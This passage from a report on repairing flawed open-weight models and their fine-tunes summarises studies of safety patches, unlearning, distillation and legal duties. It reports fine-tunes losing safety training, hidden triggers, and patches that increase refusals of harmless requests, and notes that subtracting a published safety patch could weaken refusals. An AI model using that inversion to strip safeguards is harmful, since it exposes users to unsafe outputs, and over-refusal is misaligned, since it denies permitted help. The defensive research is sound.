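Changes from the nearest version worked as well as training the final version directly, while those from distant versions ruined its existing ability. Lin and colleagues conclude that the transfer works best when models along the straight line between the two models' weights also perform well. Ordinary fine-tunes lie close to their parent, so the transfer may work for them. A model like Cursor's Composer 2, which got most of its training after branching from its parent, may be too far away.

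The method can also transfer a correction from one release to another. When Lin and colleagues added the chat training of Llama 3.0 to the pretrained Llama 3.1, the newer model's score for following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3 per cent, slightly above the 80.5 per cent scored by Meta's own chat version.

### Tests of one patch on many children

Some safety patches are meant for the original model rather than its descendants. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed weight differences from models and added them to the same models. In a chat version of Llama 2, this cut the success rate of attacks from 24 to about 7 per cent and reduced mistaken refusals.

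Two studies from 2026 apply one patch to many fine-tunes of the same parent. The parents were sound and the fine-tunes had lost some of their safety training, which is the reverse of the situation with a flawed Alder. But the studies test whether a patch prepared once, without access to the fine-tunes, works on all of them.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used models that strangers had published, often with incomplete records of their training. They ran the parent on harmful and harmless prompts and found the direction v in which its activations differed. The patch for each table of weights W is

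ΔW = λ v(vᵀW).

With λ at 0.2, as in their main tests on small models, the patch makes the component of a layer's output along v about a fifth larger. They applied the patch to seven public fine-tunes of a small Llama chat model and to the chat model's pretrained version. They compared it with RESTA, an older patch for fine-tuned models that adds the weight difference between the chat model and a deliberately unsafe copy. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

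| Models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight derivatives, average | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With the new patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |

The patch more than restored the lost refusals of harmful requests, but it also made the derivatives refuse more harmless ones. Each method raised the average of the four scores by 2.3 points, though the new patch made three of the eight derivatives worse. On four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals of harmful requests rose by 5.6 points but acceptance of harmless ones fell by 7.6, so the overall average dropped slightly.

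These gains are uncertain as well as small. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. Using a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss.

Han and Takahashi also could not predict which children would benefit. They measured how closely each child's refusal direction matched the parent's, but one child with a poor match gained 6.5 points overall, while another with an almost perfect match gained 0.1. An owner therefore has to test the patched model on its own tasks. The harmless prompts used to compute v also mattered. In one child, replacing them with ordinary instructions turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5.

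A patch can work much better if its makers train it to handle many possible children. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned the parent a little on harmful and ordinary examples, then froze it and trained an adapter to restore its refusals without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. The adapter had to keep working as the parent's weights changed and its behaviour got worse. In terms of the earlier formula, this training discourages corrections whose effect depends heavily on Δ.

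The researchers then added the finished adapter to separate fine-tunes of the original parent. With the adapter, 12 Llama and Qwen fine-tunes trained on harmful data gave safe answers to between 94 and 100 per cent of harmful requests. With RESTA, the figure was 50 per cent or less for 11 of the 12. The adapter changed scores on the fine-tunes' own tasks by at most 1.7 points. A stronger RESTA setting raised the share of safe answers from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent on one harmful fine-tune, but it cut a harmless fine-tune's score for summarising conversations from 50.4 to 6.3.

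The contrast with the public fine-tunes doesn't prove that trained patches work better in practice, because the two studies used different tests and Li and colleagues made all their fine-tunes themselves. They also assumed that a company hosts the fine-tunes and applies the patch before customers get access. Nobody has that control over the models on Hugging Face. Both studies also concern refusals, for which researchers have plenty of training examples and tests.

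### Removing knowledge, and side effects

Some researchers have tried to carry over the removal of knowledge, known as *unlearning*. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, look for a weight change that makes unwanted text less likely while altering other outputs as little as possible. If g is the direction that suppresses the unwanted text fastest, and G measures how much each weight change disturbs the outputs to be kept, the correction is

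c = ηG⁻¹g.

Suppose g is (1, 1), and changing the second weight disturbs other outputs 100 times as much as changing the first. The correction is then proportional to (1, 0.01), so nearly all of it goes into the first weight. McKinney and colleagues found that further fine-tuning weakened the unlearning. Adding the same correction again often restored it, and did so more effectively than corrections from other methods.

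They computed G from text that the original developer wanted to preserve. Alder's company would not have the hospital's discharge letters, so its correction might disturb skills that matter only to the hospital. Skills related to the one being removed are especially at risk. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), using this kind of arithmetic to remove the first Harry Potter book from a small model also damaged its performance on the second book, and damaged its performance on a less similar text by a smaller amount. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, likewise describes subtracting a task vector as effective in theory when the removed task is unrelated or contrary to those the model should keep.

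Publishing a safety patch also carries a risk, because subtracting the patch from a model instead of adding it may weaken the model's refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore recommend releasing such patches in stages, after a review for misuse. This would protect sound models but make the repair harder to get for owners the publisher doesn't know about.

A developer can also repair a model without changing its weights. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes of 50 artificial tokens, which a customer's software puts before every input. A prefix adds about 0.003 per cent to the number of weights in a seven-billion-weight Llama 2, and training one requires only the written answers of a safer model. The prefixes reduced toxic language and gender bias to levels near those of the safer models. Each prefix was trained for a particular model, so a fine-tuned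 version of that model might respond differently. The flaw also returns wherever someone leaves the prefix out, as with the instruction that kept goblins out of Codex.

### Training again, or starting afresh

Instead of waiting for a patch, the hospital group could fine-tune Alder-Clinic again. The training examples would need to bring out the flaw and show the correct response, since training only on clean discharge letters would leave a hidden trigger or an unrelated refusal in place. The result also depends on how the model went wrong. Li and colleagues tested OneShot, a method that briefly retrains a damaged model on a few safety examples. OneShot raised Llama's share of safe answers to 100 per cent after one kind of harmful training, but only to 13 per cent after another.

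Retraining from the corrected Alder is more dependable, provided that the hospital still has its letters and training settings. Adding the old changes Δ to the corrected parent without retraining gives the same weights as adding the correction c to the child, because (W + c) + Δ = (W + Δ) + c. It therefore fails whenever adding the correction to the child fails. Only new training can fit the hospital's changes to the corrected weights.

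The parent's correction may not last. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

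This suggests a way to clean a parent thoroughly: suppress the unwanted ability, then distil the result into a fresh network. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing. The student's initial weights are

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN,

where θₛ is the suppressed model, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how far the student moves from the old weights. With enough damage, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computing, and people had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

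Few owners of derivatives could afford this repair, so the original developer would have to do it. Lee and colleagues' experiments removed abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, and dispositions may respond differently. Distilling into a fresh network largely avoids subliminal learning, but a partly damaged copy keeps some of the old weights and might pick the disposition up again, a possibility Lee and colleagues did not test.

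Thorough cleaning also makes descendants harder to repair. A newly distilled Alder would have weights unrelated to the old ones, so the difference between the old and new weights would be useless as a patch. Old adapters wouldn't work with the new model either, so every owner of a descendant would have to train again.

### Notices, records and legal duties

These repairs happen only if the derivative's owner acts, and owners have few reasons to. Hugging Face shows scanner results on model pages, but developers who load models from code don't see these warnings there. For software libraries, tools such as npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot check a project's components against published vulnerabilities and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar check for models, which would show a warning or require approval when software requests a flagged model.

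Following existing security advice can delay repairs. Hugging Face recommends that developers pin their software to one exact version of a model, so that nobody can tamper with it later. Software set up this way also won't load a corrected version until someone changes the setting. Removing the flawed version from the hub would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. An AI bill of materials for the hospital's model could name Alder and the version used, so software could check them against a list of flawed models. Nguyen and colleagues consider such records immature as a source of security and provenance information. They recommend combining them with vulnerability records that follow a model through its fine-tunes and applications. If the flaw is a disposition, a useful record would also need a test that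 owners can run, because a child model may have inherited the flaw only weakly or not at all.

Licences could require owners to install corrections, but the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which cover many open-weight models, don't. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, does call for users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Such a clause is hard to enforce against owners whom the developer can't identify. Fine-tunes on the hub also often have looser licences than their parents, so people who build on them may never see the clause.

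European law places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and someone who modifies a model substantially can become a provider too. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model of fixed size, computing is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If Alder's training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. A hospital that fine-tunes Alder on 100 million tokens uses one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

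Most fine-tunes, adapters and merges therefore fall far below the threshold. A company whose modification exceeds it has duties only for that modification, and for most models these duties cover documentation and copyright, not repairs. Other rules, such as those for medical devices, may still require the hospital to deal with a known fault. They would apply because of how the hospital uses the model, regardless of which model it was derived from.

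### How much of a family a repair can reach

Suppose that records reveal 40 per cent of Alder's descendants, half of the owners respond and the correction works in 80 per cent of cases. The share repaired is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16.

In a hypothetical case with 10,000 descendants, investigators find 4,000, the owners of 2,000 of those act, and 1,600 are repaired, which is 16 per cent of the total. A better patch alone achieves little, because even a perfect one would raise that share only to 20 per cent. The share would rise to 32 per cent if every owner who got a warning acted on it, and to 40 per cent if records let investigators find every descendant.

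Counting models is misleading when a few of them have most of the users. If descendant i accounts for a share uᵢ of all use, the expected share of use that the repair reaches is

R = Σ uᵢdᵢrᵢsᵢ,

where d, r and s are the chances that investigators find the model, its owner responds and the correction works. Suppose that one popular descendant has 60 per cent of the use and 999 others share the rest. With the same chances for every model, R is still 16 per cent on average. But the actual result would be about 66 per cent if the popular model is repaired and about 6 per cent if it isn't.

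| What investigators achieve | Expected share of use repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| The same chances for every model | 16.0 |
| They are certain to find the popular model | 30.4 |
| They also find all 999 others | 40.0 |
| They find the popular model and its owner agrees to act, with the usual chances for the others | 54.4 |

Once investigators have found the popular model, persuading its owner to act does more than tracing all the other descendants. A heavily used model is often easy to find, although Cursor's users had to work out for themselves that Composer 2 came from Kimi. Someone other than the original developer may have made the popular model, as with the quantized copy of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

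The calculation also assumes that users switch to the repaired version. If only half of them do, because their software is set to use the old one or they never update the app, the 54.4 per cent falls to 27.2.
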